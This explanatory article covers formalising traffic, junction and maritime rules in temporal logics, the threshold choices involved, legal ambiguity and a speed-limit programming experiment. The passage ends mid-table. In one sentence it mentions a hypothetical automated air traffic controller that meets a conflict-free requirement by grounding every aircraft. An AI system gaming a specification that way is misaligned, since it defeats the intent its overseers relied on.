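# Deriving Formal Specifications for Autonomous Systems from Regulatory Text and Expert Demonstrations

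## Formal specifications and the two sources they are drawn from

A formal specification states what a system should do, in a language whose semantics are exact enough to determine whether any recorded behaviour satisfies it. Computer scientists first wrote formal specifications to check programs and circuits, and now also write them for autonomous systems, meaning cars, aircraft, ships and software agents that act without a person supervising each decision. An autonomous car has to follow the rules of the road, for example, and a computer can check whether it does only after someone has put those rules into a form the computer can evaluate.

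Most of the raw material for formal specifications comes from two sources. The first is law in a broad sense, including statutes, highway codes, court decisions and technical standards. The second is demonstrations, which are recordings of competent people doing the task. Translating either into a formula is harder than it looks, even for a rule as plain as "stop at the stop line before entering".

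### One rule and one recorded drive

A learner driver needs little more than the written rule to know what to do at a stop sign. Under Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, drivers "MUST stop behind the line" and should then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The Hong Kong Transport Department's version adds that drivers must stop even if there is no traffic on the major road. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) formalises Rule 171 and two other UK junction rules.

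A computer needs much more, beginning with a map. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) represents a stop line as a line segment between two points and a stop sign as the number 206, its number in the German traffic regulations. The model attaches both to the short stretch of lane leading up to the junction. A vehicle's state has six entries: its position along a reference path, its sideways offset from that path, its speed, its acceleration, its orientation and the stretches of lane it occupies. A separate function computes the position of the front bumper, since a car's front may be over the line while its centre is still behind it. The model leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and it assumes that the car has a clear view of the whole junction.

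A sequence of such states over time is a trace. Here is an invented one, with one row per second:

| Second | Bumper to line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Standing at line | Safe gap | In junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2 | no | yes | no |
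| 6 | −3.0 | 4 | no | yes | yes |

The last three columns hold predicates, conditions that are true or false at one moment of a trace. "Standing at line" here means the speed is zero and the bumper is at most two metres short of the line. The Highway Code gives neither number, and a real speed sensor seldom reads exactly zero, so someone had to choose the thresholds. "Safe gap" is harder to define because it depends on where the other vehicles are and how fast they are coming. Replacing such expressions with measurable conditions is difficult enough to be a subject of its own.

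### Putting the moments in order

A predicate judges a single moment, while the stop rule is about what has to happen before what. Temporal logic supplies the missing part. The simplest version in common use, linear temporal logic (LTL), takes the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and adds four operators:

- *Next p* is true at a moment if p is true one step later. At second 1 of the trace, "next, standing at line" is true.
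- *Eventually p* is true if p holds now or at some later moment. At second 0, "eventually in junction" is true, thanks to the last row.
- *Always p* is true if p holds now and at every later moment. "Always, if in junction then safe gap" is true of the whole trace.
- *p until q* is true if q holds now or later and p holds at every moment before that. "Not in junction, until standing at line" is true at second 0: the car is outside the junction at seconds 0 and 1 and standing at the line at second 2.

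The last two formulas, joined by "and", state the stop rule reasonably well for one car at one junction. The LTL version of Rule 171 that Schwammberger and Alves carry over from earlier work is less accurate. It has this structure: if there is a stop sign, then always (stop, until there is a safe gap and the gap lasts until the car enters). An "until" is satisfied at once if its right-hand side already holds. A car that rolls over the line at an empty junction has a safe gap from the start, and the gap lasts until it enters. On a recording that ends there, the car satisfies the formula without ever stopping, which the Hong Kong wording forbids. The careful driver in the table breaks the formula at second 0, when the car is neither stationary nor facing a safe gap. The formula was meant for a software agent choosing what to do at the junction, where "stop" can stand for the decision to brake.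 Under that reading the careful driver satisfies the formula, but so does the car that rolls through the empty junction.

Schwammberger and Alves object that LTL treats "safe gap" as a symbol with no geometric meaning. Most of their paper is about a spatial logic in which one can write that a stretch of road in front of a car is free.

LTL also cannot express a duration, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out. A chain of "next" operators can count samples, but then the meaning of the formula changes with the recording rate. Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts a time interval on each operator. The version that Maierhofer and colleagues use also has operators for the past, such as "once", which is true if something held at an earlier moment within the interval. The stop rule then becomes "always, if in junction, then once within the last ten seconds standing at line". The driver in the table satisfies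 this and the rolling car does not. The ten-second limit is another choice, and a driver who stops properly but then gets stuck in the junction behind a queue for fifteen seconds breaks the formula.

### Measuring by how much

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time intervals and allows predicates to be inequalities over measured quantities. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give the example of a vehicle whose distance to an obstacle must stay at or above some minimum at all future times. They note that STL's inventors intended it for monitoring signals, not for proving properties of designs.

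Because the predicates are inequalities, each has a margin, and from the margins one can compute a robustness value: positive if the trace satisfies the formula, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the further the trace is from changing sides. Take a requirement that appears among the examples in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024), to stay below 50 km/h always, and a drive whose highest recorded speed is 47 km/h. The margin at each moment is 50 minus the speed, and "always" takes the smallest margin on the trace:

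robustness = min over t of (50 − v(t)) = 50 − 47 = 3 km/h

If the car had reached 53 km/h for even an instant, the value would be −3 km/h. Among the other operators, "eventually" takes the largest margin over time, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. For "p until q", each moment at which q could take over gets a score, which is the smallest of q's margin at that moment and p's margins before it. The value is the largest of these scores.

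Robustness reflects only the worst moment, so a driver who sat at 47 km/h for an hour and one who reached it for a second both get 3. It is also hard to combine across rules that use different units. In the table, "eventually, bumper beyond the line" has a robustness of 3 metres. Joining it to the speed rule with "and" gives the smaller of 3 km/h and 3 m, which has no meaningful unit. If the speed is restated in metres per second, its margin becomes 0.83, so the speed rule now determines the result although neither the drive nor the rule has changed. Anyone who uses robustness for several rules at once has to scale them first, which requires a judgement about which shortfalls matter.

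Some requirements cannot be expressed in any of these logics. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of requiring a robot to take the shortest possible route. One trace is not enough to check this, because the answer depends on the routes the robot did not take. Other requirements can be expressed in principle, but the formulas become unreadable. They also cite the requirement that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there, which looks simple in English but becomes a notoriously unwieldy LTL formula.

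### If-then rules

Rule-based specifications use conditions and conclusions instead of temporal formulas, as in "if the light is red, decelerate to a stop", an example from *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). The conclusion can be an action, a duty or a further fact. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, lets such rules express duties that can be broken. According to Manas and colleagues, rule-based planners fell out of favour because they were rigid, but are still used because people can read them.

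The German junction rules contain a small system of this kind. Maierhofer and colleagues give each sign a priority number for each direction of travel: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for a road with no sign, and 5 for going straight ahead on a signed priority road. The vehicle with the higher number has the right of way.

If-then rules do not represent time well. In the rule "if there is a stop sign and the car has not yet stopped, then stop", the condition "has not yet stopped" depends on the car's whole approach to the sign, but the rule does not represent that history explicitly. Maierhofer and colleagues criticize answer set programming (a way of computing with if-then rules) and ontologies because neither represents time directly, so their users hide it inside the predicates. If-then rules handle exceptions well, particularly as defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless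 a stronger rule defeats them. If-then rules can also be combined with temporal logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses rules in LTL but splits each one into a premise about the current situation and a conclusion, and puts the exceptions into the premise.

### What a specification is for

The most direct use is monitoring, in which a program evaluates the formula on a trace, during or after the drive, and reports any violation. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their junction rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated traffic participants. The same methods can be applied to other people's driving. Manas and colleagues describe work by Gressenbuch and Althoff, who trained a neural network on robustness values to predict which nearby drivers were about to break a rule.

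A specification can also restrict a planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed. If a rule can be written as an inequality, such as a minimum distance, engineers can add it to the planner's optimisation as a constraint. If the rule can sometimes be overridden, they make it a penalty instead. Manas and colleagues mention a coarser method, in which the planner removes overtaking from the available manoeuvres when the car recognises a no-passing zone.

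Engineers can also try to prove that a system meets its specification. A model checker explores every possible execution of a finite model of the system, and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample, a trace that violates it. Theorem provers can handle more kinds of system but need an expert to guide them. Both can find faults that testing tends to miss. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous car whose path planner, safety braking and steering limiter were each straightforward on their own. On a sharp turn, the steering limit pushed the car off its path, so the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also give the standard warning that a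 proof about the model applies to the real vehicle only as far as the vehicle resembles the model.

Finally, engineers can use specifications to generate tests. In falsification, a search program varies details of the scenario, such as other cars' speeds or when one of them brakes, and looks for a run that violates the formula. Robustness helps guide the search, since a run with a margin of 3 km/h is closer to failure than one with a margin of 12 km/h.

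All of these uses take the formula as given. Verification checks whether a system satisfies its specification, while validation checks whether the specification expresses what its authors intended, which requires separate methods. For example, a car that rolls through every empty junction could pass verification against the Rule 171 formula.

### What law leaves out and what demonstrations leave out

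Law is the obvious first source, because autonomous systems take over jobs whose duties regulators have already written down. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) draws its motorway rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. But all these texts were written for people. Sogokon and colleagues remark that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in the Highway Code leaves it as imprecise as before. This imprecision does little harm with human drivers, since the examiner in a driving test interprets the rules and watches for violations.

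Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, worry less about vague wording, which readers can at least see, than about what regulators never wrote down because no human needed to be told. Regulators assume that a trained pilot will behave professionally, but their requirements for aircraft don't spell out what that involves. Everyone takes it for granted that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can tell from an odd vibration that something is wrong, and doesn't want to crash. Software has none of this knowledge or motivation by default. An automated air traffic controller could meet a requirement to keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, unless someone also specified how much traffic it has to let through. Fisher and colleagues suggest identifying what a human licence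 examines and what the examiners assume without testing, then turning both into properties to verify. This is a sensible list of places to look, though they call it an outline that needs more work.

Demonstrations can show some of the unwritten part, because skilled people act on it. A recording can show how early a good driver brakes and how large a gap she accepts, but it does not contain the rule she was following. In the table above, the driver reached the line when there was no safe gap, so she may have stopped because of the sign or because of the traffic. The seven rows fit both explanations, and they fit "never stand less than a metre from the line" just as well. Recordings also don't cover situations that nobody recorded. Fisher and colleagues raise this objection to process mining, which reconstructs a formal model of a process from logs of past runs. They argue that a certificate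 based on such a model covers only the runs in the logs.

In practice, people combine the two sources. Manas and colleagues report a compliance monitor by Yu and co-workers that takes a duty from the law and sets its numerical threshold from data. Yu and co-workers used hundreds of recorded lane changes to work out how much sideways movement usually counts as interfering with another driver. Whether ordinary driving is the right standard for a legal duty is a separate and difficult question.

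### How far systematic derivation has got

In 2020 Fisher and colleagues called it "a hopeless task" to run existing algorithms on existing standards and expect a clean, complete formal specification. One of their examples was ARSENAL, a tool that translates English requirements into LTL and had trouble with the different ways English expresses negation. They listed better methods for systematically deriving properties as an open research problem. In 2023 Sogokon and colleagues judged it impractical to formalise all of the British Rules of the Air, which are about 15,000 words long. The best-known attempt, by Webster and co-workers, had covered three short passages.

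Manas and colleagues take a milder view in 2025 but report no solution. Most research still handles a subset of the rules, and encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keeping it up to date remains "daunting". Language models can process large amounts of raw legal text, but nobody can yet guarantee that they interpret it correctly. The survey recommends semi-automatic tools that keep a human in the loop.

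The verdict "hopeless" was about tools that had trouble with negation, and it is now out of date. The 2025 doubts about language models may become outdated as quickly. The unwritten assumptions are probably a more lasting problem, because even an accurate translation of a regulation won't include what the regulation leaves unstated. A language model might well guess these assumptions, since its training text includes plenty about pilots and seat belts, but someone would still have to decide whether the guesses match what the regulator meant.

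## Turning the words of a rule into measurable conditions

Concretisation means replacing a legal expression, such as "sufficient distance", with a condition that a computer can evaluate on a trace. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, distinguish it from codification, which leaves the vague expressions in the formula as undefined symbols. "Always, if overtaking has begun, then keep a safe distance to the rear" is codified, but nobody can check it until someone defines "overtaking" and "safe distance". Rizaldi and colleagues found concretisation harder than codification, and it involves most of the disputable decisions.

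### From the statute to the formula

Maierhofer and colleagues formalize motorway rules in four steps. They extract the rules from legal sources, restate each one precisely in ordinary language, define the predicates it needs, and combine the predicates into a formula. The duty to keep a distance from the vehicle in front illustrates all four steps.

The main source for the rule on following distance is § 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation, which Esterle and his co-authors quote in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. A driver behind another vehicle "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance", enough to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". The Vienna Convention has a matching provision. Rizaldi and colleagues consulted court decisions and legal commentaries and found that "sufficient" has no fixed value. The distance is sufficient if the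 following driver could stop behind the vehicle in front if it braked hard without warning. This distance depends on the road surface, both vehicles' speeds and, for a human driver, reaction time.

The second step splits the provision in two, because the same paragraph also restricts when a driver may brake. The part on distance has a condition (another vehicle is ahead in the same lane) and a duty (keep a gap that prevents a collision even if that vehicle suddenly stops). Maierhofer and colleagues add that a driver whose gap shrinks because someone cuts in has a set time to restore it. They write this restatement in ordinary language so that lawyers can compare it with the law before anyone writes a formula. The restatement omits the words "as a rule", so the allowance for cutting in is the only exception left. The version by Esterle and colleagues has no exceptions.

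The third step supplies four predicates:

- *In same lane.* The map divides the road into lanelets, short stretches with a left and a right boundary, and chains of lanelets form lanes. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they touch a common lane. A car astride a lane marking is therefore in both lanes and owes a distance to the vehicles ahead in each.
- *In front of.* The other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the car's own front bumper.
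- *Cut in.* The other vehicle overlaps the car's lane and at least one more, and is heading towards the car's lane.
- *Keeps safe distance.* The gap between the bumpers is larger than a computed safe distance.

The fourth step joins the conditions into a rule that the car must always keep a safe distance from another vehicle if that vehicle is in front of it in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds. A monitor evaluates the rule for every other vehicle within sensor range.

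This last step is easy to get wrong. The motorway paper's printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is decelerating, then …". An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so read literally, the definition counts a car cruising at constant speed as braking unnecessarily. The program that Maierhofer and colleagues ran must have used a different definition, since it flagged only about 5% of vehicles for unnecessary braking. Replacing "if … then" with "and" gives the meaning they evidently intended.

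### How large a sufficient distance is

The safe distance itself comes from school physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after *v/a* seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose the front car brakes from speed v_f, and the rear car, travelling at v_r, carries on for a reaction time δ before braking equally hard. From the moment the front car starts to brake, the two cover these distances:

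front car: v_f²/(2a)

rear car: v_r·δ + v_r²/(2a)

The rear car stops short of the front car if the original gap was larger than the difference:

safe gap = v_r²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a) + v_r·δ

With the rear car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the front car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), braking of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, this gives 56.3 − 39.1 + 30, or about 47 m.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions. This is enough when both cars brake equally hard and the rear car starts at least as fast as the front one, because the rear car is then never slower, so the gap between them is smallest when both have stopped.

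Comparing stopping points isn't enough when the rear car has better brakes. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and everything else stays as before, the comparison gives a safe gap of 8 m. But even if the cars start 12 m apart, the rear car hits the front one less than two seconds after the front one begins to brake, before the rear car's better brakes can make up for its late start. The rear car needs a gap of about 17 m.

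Rizaldi and colleagues handle this by distinguishing five cases, according to where the rear car would stop and where it is when its driver reacts. They derived a threshold for each case and combined them into one checking procedure. Using Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical proof, they proved that the procedure accepts a gap exactly when no collision follows. Isabelle also generated the monitoring code from the proved definitions. Their example used floating-point numbers in place of exact real numbers, so the proof does not cover rounding errors. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the awkward case by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder than the one behind.

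### The numbers that decide who is in breach

A proof can verify the arithmetic, but it doesn't determine the deceleration *a* or the reaction time δ. Rizaldi and colleagues used 8 m/s² and one second for every car in their example. Maierhofer and colleagues used 10 m/s² for the rear vehicle, 10.5 m/s² for the front one and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. German driving schools teach a simpler rule of thumb, "half the speedometer", which sets the distance in metres at half the speed in km/h, or 54 m at 108 km/h.

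Take the same two cars as before, at 108 and 90 km/h, with 35 m between them:

| Assumption | Required gap | Rear driver at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 8 m/s², reaction 1 s | 47 m | in breach |
| Both brake at 8 m/s², reaction 0.3 s | 26 m | complies |
| Both brake at 6 m/s², reaction 1 s | 53 m | in breach |
| Rear 10 m/s², front 10.5 m/s², reaction 0.3 s | 24 m | complies |
| Half the speedometer | 54 m | in breach |

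The "half the speedometer" rule sets the following distance to what a car covers in 1.8 seconds, whatever the car in front is doing. At 108 km/h, that is 54 m. The rule is stricter than the formula in steady traffic. If both cars travel at 108 km/h and brake at 8 m/s², the braking terms cancel and the formula requires only the 30 m covered during the reaction time. The rule is laxer when a car closes in on a much slower one. If the car in front is travelling at 54 km/h, the formula requires 72 m.

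Since most following happens at nearly equal speeds, the reaction time matters more than the braking. If both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h and brake equally hard, a reaction time of one second requires a gap of 30 m, 0.3 seconds requires 9 m, and with a reaction time of zero any gap counts as safe. Esterle and colleagues found far more violations than an earlier study that had assumed instant reactions, and they attributed the difference to the one-second reaction time they had added.

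Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which may suit a computer, but they applied it to recordings of human drivers. They also assumed braking at 10 m/s², which requires good tyres and a dry road, although according to the commentaries the distance depends on the road surface. Both assumptions favour the driver, so more of the recorded drivers would be in breach under a stricter reading of the same law.

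### Other vague words

Several expressions in the speed rules are similarly imprecise. An overtaking driver must travel at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken. A court in Zweibrücken had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues, finding no other figure, used it for cars too. A different provision lets a driver pass a slow queue on the right at only slightly higher speed, and Maierhofer and colleagues took "slightly" to mean a difference of at most 20 km/h. A car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is thus substantially faster under one formalisation and slightly faster under the other. The two formalisations don't contradict each other, because they cover different provisions, but they show how loosely the words constrain the numbers.

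Some thresholds make a rule almost impossible to break. Drivers may not go so slowly that they impede traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues interpret this as a ban on driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed, so a car going 70 km/h on a road with a 120 km/h limit complies. They define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less. Several rules relax in dense traffic, but the regulation gives no density figure that an autonomous vehicle could use, so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 m.

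The German regulation doesn't define "overtaking". Rizaldi and colleagues detect it from four moments: the car first touches the lane divider, is completely in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is completely back in its original lane. Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 Federal Court of Justice decision under which simply passing a vehicle counts as overtaking. Under that decision, a car that has been in the left lane all along and passes ten lorries overtakes ten times, but the four-moment detector registers no overtaking. Proving that the detector correctly implements its own definition would not fix this mismatch with the law.

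The overtaking driver must also return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote that the car starts to merge if and only if the gap to the overtaken vehicle is large enough. They tested their rules on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, produced by a trajectory planner, and it failed only this one. The "if" half requires the car to start merging the instant the gap becomes safe, so a delay of one sample breaks the rule. The manoeuvre satisfied a weaker version, in which the car merges *only if* the gap is safe. Esterle and colleagues deliberately adopted the same relaxation. But a driver who never returns to the right lane also satisfies the weaker version. A sensible middle course would be to choose a time limit for returning, which could be expressed in signal temporal logic, as Rizaldi and colleagues note.

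### What the recordings showed

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their motorway rules on the highD dataset, drone recordings of German motorway traffic, with more than 2,500 vehicles observed for several seconds each. They report the share of vehicles that complied. Turned round, the figures are:

| Rule | Vehicles in breach |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 37.1% |
| Speed limit | 22.1% |
| No unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
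| No driving faster than traffic to the left | 0.8% |
| No impeding of traffic | 0.2% |
| No stopping; no U-turns or reversing; emergency lane | 0% |
| At least one of the above | 63.4% |

The zeros show only that these rules raise no false alarms in flowing traffic, because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or sat in a traffic jam. A ninth rule, about making room for vehicles joining the motorway, had to be tested on a separate scenario because the recordings contain no slip roads. The 37% also needs careful interpretation, because one momentary violation is enough to put a vehicle in breach.

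Esterle and colleagues instead measured how much of the time drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead, using recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. The share was about 8% in the German recording and about 4% in the Chinese one. These figures cannot be compared with the 37%, because many drivers may each be too close for only a short time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. About 1% of German vehicles and just over 2% of Chinese ones failed to merge alternately where a lane ended. The team also used the recordings to find and correct mistakes in the predicates, reasoning that a rule nearly everyone breaks has probably been formalized incorrectly.

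### Junctions

Motorway rules mostly require knowing only which vehicle is ahead of which. At a junction, the rules also depend on where each vehicle came from, where it is going, what the lights show and which vehicle has priority. For their second set of rules, Maierhofer and colleagues therefore label the lanelets as incoming, outgoing or oncoming relative to each vehicle, and define a conflict area where two paths cross.

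A car in the conflict area "endangers" another driver if it makes the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m, or if the other vehicle will reach the area within one second. After the other vehicle has left, the car has to wait half a second before entering. Part of this definition depends on future events. A monitor working on a recording can use the next second of data, but a car at the junction has to predict what the other driver will do.

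The rule for yellow lights, which draws on several court decisions, requires the car to stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 24 m to stop the car, so a car 30 m from the junction must stop and one 20 m away may continue.

For a stop sign, the car has to stand still for three seconds with the line less than a metre ahead. The researchers set both values. The careful driver in the stop-sign trace would fail both conditions, because they stood exactly one metre from the line for less than three seconds.

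At two junctions from inD, a dataset of German intersections recorded by drone, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop rule. Maierhofer and colleagues call that comparatively low, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. If fewer than half faced the sign, at least a fifth of those must have broken the rule. Most violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. Nearly all drivers respected priority and gave way when turning left. For traffic lights, the team used simulated traffic, in which about 18% of vehicles broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. They also built scenarios by hand, since neither the recordings nor the simulations were guaranteed to contain every situation.

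### Rules for ships

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGS, date from 1972 and contain 38 rules. Krasowski and Althoff say their paper *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* was the first to put some of them into temporal logic. Because the open sea has no lanes, two ships must first work out from their positions and courses what kind of encounter they are in, which determines their roles. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its right is the give-way vessel and must turn away, while the other is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course. In a head-on encounter, both must turn right. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the one it is passing.

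All of this applies only if the ships are at risk of colliding, so the formalisation also needs a predicate for collision risk. Krasowski and Althoff draw a circle around one ship, large enough to account for the size of both, and then the cone of directions from the second ship that would hit the circle. They shift the cone by the first ship's velocity. If the second ship's velocity falls inside the shifted cone, the ships will collide unless one changes course or speed. The predicate also checks whether the collision could happen within a chosen time.

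The regulations define some of the angles. For example, a ship is overtaking another if it approaches from within 67.5° of dead astern. They don't define the width of the head-on sector, and the choice of width can change a ship's duty. The literature uses 5° or 10° to either side of the bow. Suppose a second ship approaches from 7° off the first ship's port bow, on a course 7° away from directly opposite. With a 10° sector, the encounter is head-on and the first ship must turn to starboard, but with a 5° sector it is a crossing and the first ship must hold its course.

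The timing is also more elaborate than on motorways. An encounter must last for a reaction time before the duty begins, so that momentary alignments don't trigger it. The give-way vessel must then turn far enough for the other to notice, within a set time, and the encounter must be over after a further interval. The condition for "safe speed" is much cruder. The rule mentions visibility and traffic density, but Krasowski and Althoff assume open sea and light traffic, so they count any speed from zero up to the typical limit of a ship's engine as safe, which in practice excludes only moving backwards.

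They evaluated the rules on position reports from over 1,200 vessels in three coastal areas of the United States. Their assumptions exclude poor visibility, shallow water, marked channels, and vessels that aren't under power. Later work has built on the formulas without widening the scope much. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) adds a rule for emergencies, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) restates the three give-way rules in signal temporal logic. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring under uncertainty, is again limited to power-driven vessels on the open sea and considers only two vessels at a time, although a ship with a neighbour on each side may have to turn for one and hold its course for the other.

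### Free space at a British junction

The motorway formula measures the gap between two particular vehicles, but a driver waiting to enter a junction needs a stretch of unoccupied road. In the spatial logic that Schwammberger and Alves use for the UK junction rules, a safe gap is a free stretch at least as long as the car. This definition does not include speed, so a car-length of empty road qualifies even if a van is about to enter it. A separate check compares the paths that road users have claimed or already occupy, and it detects a conflict if the van's path overlaps the car's.

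Schwammberger and Alves had to guess what some of the Highway Code's wording meant. The Code doesn't specify where or when drivers should "watch out for road users", so they assumed always, at junctions. It also tells drivers to "look all around before emerging". They took emerging to mean leaving the junction, and their formula applies to a car that is already on the crossing. This is probably a misreading, because Rule 172 refers to emerging "from a junction with broken white lines across the road", which suggests the moment when a driver crosses the line onto the main road. On that reading, the driver should look before crossing the line.

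Schwammberger and Alves formalised three of the 14 junction rules and expected few difficulties with the other 11. They had not tried the three on recorded traffic.

### What it costs to do this by hand

Rizaldi and colleagues covered three sentences of the section on overtaking. Two of the paper's eight authors came from a research centre for robot law in Würzburg. The nine motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues needed about two dozen numerical parameters, and the five junction rules needed another eight. Choosing a value for each parameter is a small legal decision, and few of the values are based on a court ruling. Esterle and colleagues worked without lawyers and wrote that legal experts still had to verify their analysis.

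Esterle and colleagues' rules, like the German junction rules, leave out pedestrians and cyclists. The team also set aside poor visibility, signalling, parking and breakdowns, and postponed lane choice and right of way. These omissions are a reasonable way to keep a first project manageable, but they exclude many of the situations in which a mistake would hurt someone outside a car, and in which the driver has to use judgement.

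Some of this work can be reused across projects. Esterle and colleagues took their safe-distance calculation from Rizaldi and colleagues, and Krasowski and Althoff based their marine monitor on the motorway monitor. The legal choices are harder to reuse. When Esterle and colleagues applied the Zweibrücken court's 10 km/h threshold for "substantially" to the Chinese recording, drivers there broke the rule much more often than drivers in Germany. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was Chinese law, a different local sense of "substantially", or the traffic on that stretch of road.

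## Ambiguity in legal text and who may settle it

An engineer at a car manufacturer who encodes traffic rules has to choose numbers for the rules' vague words, just as the researchers did. The reason the text is unclear partly determines how much of this anyone can settle in advance and who should do it.

### Four sources of doubt

Suppose a sign reserves a lane for "buses and taxis carrying passengers". If the last two words describe only the taxis, an empty bus may use the lane. If they describe the buses as well, it may not. This is syntactic ambiguity: every word is clear, but the sentence has two possible structures. A formula has to commit to one of them, because the brackets must go somewhere:

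bus or (taxi and carrying passengers)

(bus or taxi) and carrying passengers

Connecting words can also be ambiguous. Jespersen, Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, point out that drafters write "and/or" when they want an inclusive "or", but usually don't clarify "unless". "Do not enter the junction unless your exit is clear" forbids entering when the exit is blocked, but it is unclear whether it also permits entering whenever the exit is clear. A programmer who assumes that it does may produce a car that drives through red lights.

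Vagueness is uncertainty about where a term's boundary lies. The duty to keep a "sufficient distance" is vague. At 108 km/h, 200 m is plainly sufficient and 2 m is not, but the term doesn't set an exact threshold between them.

Open texture concerns cases that nobody had in mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that despite such doubts, the rule keeps a core of settled meaning that is enough to decide many disputes. Lon Fuller disagreed. He thought that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that seem easy, and gave the example of a working military truck that some citizens wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial.

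The difference between "vague" and "open-textured" terms matters in practice to engineers, although legal writers often treat the two words as synonyms. A number can make a vague term such as "sufficient distance" precise, but measurement cannot settle doubts about an open-textured term such as "pedestrian", whose meaning seemed clear until recently. For example, drivers must give way to pedestrians at a crossing, but measuring a suitcase-sized delivery robot that rolls onto one will not show whether it is a pedestrian.

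Sometimes the rule is clear but the facts are not, which lawyers call factual indeterminacy. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow and records a proper stop because its wheels have stopped turning. A court can call witnesses later, but the car's software has to act at once using only its sensors.

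Engineers can remove syntactic ambiguity completely before a car goes on the road, ideally by asking the drafters which structure they meant. They can also make a vague term precise, for the situations they have thought of, by choosing a number. They can only resolve open texture case by case, for example by ruling that delivery robots count as pedestrians, and the question will arise again with the next invention. Nobody can settle the facts of a future drive in advance, so engineers can only decide what the software should assume when its evidence is poor.

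*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) argues that the rules that are easy to formalise are not enough to make a car comply with the law as a whole. It also argues that many of the remaining rules use language tailored to human readers, which makes them hard to formalise and often irrelevant to an automated driver.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti published an experiment that tested the assumption that speed limits should be free of this ambiguity because the legislature has already supplied the number. They had 52 programmers automate speed-limit enforcement for one recorded commute. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two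 weeks to write their programs and worked independently. All received the same speeds, logged by a Toyota Prius's on-board computer over about an hour, and the same hand-made but realistic set of speed limits for the route.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts that one group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and also received a spoken briefing on it.

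*Strict-ish liability?*, a post from the Uehiro Centre on an Oxford ethics blog, reports that the programs issued from zero tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later put the possible total for the one-hour trip at over 500 tickets. The same route had at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

An invented example shows how correct arithmetic can produce such different totals. A car drives where the limit is 50 mph and logs its speed once a second: 49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 49, 53, 58, 59, 54, 50, 49.

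| What the program counts as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 7 |
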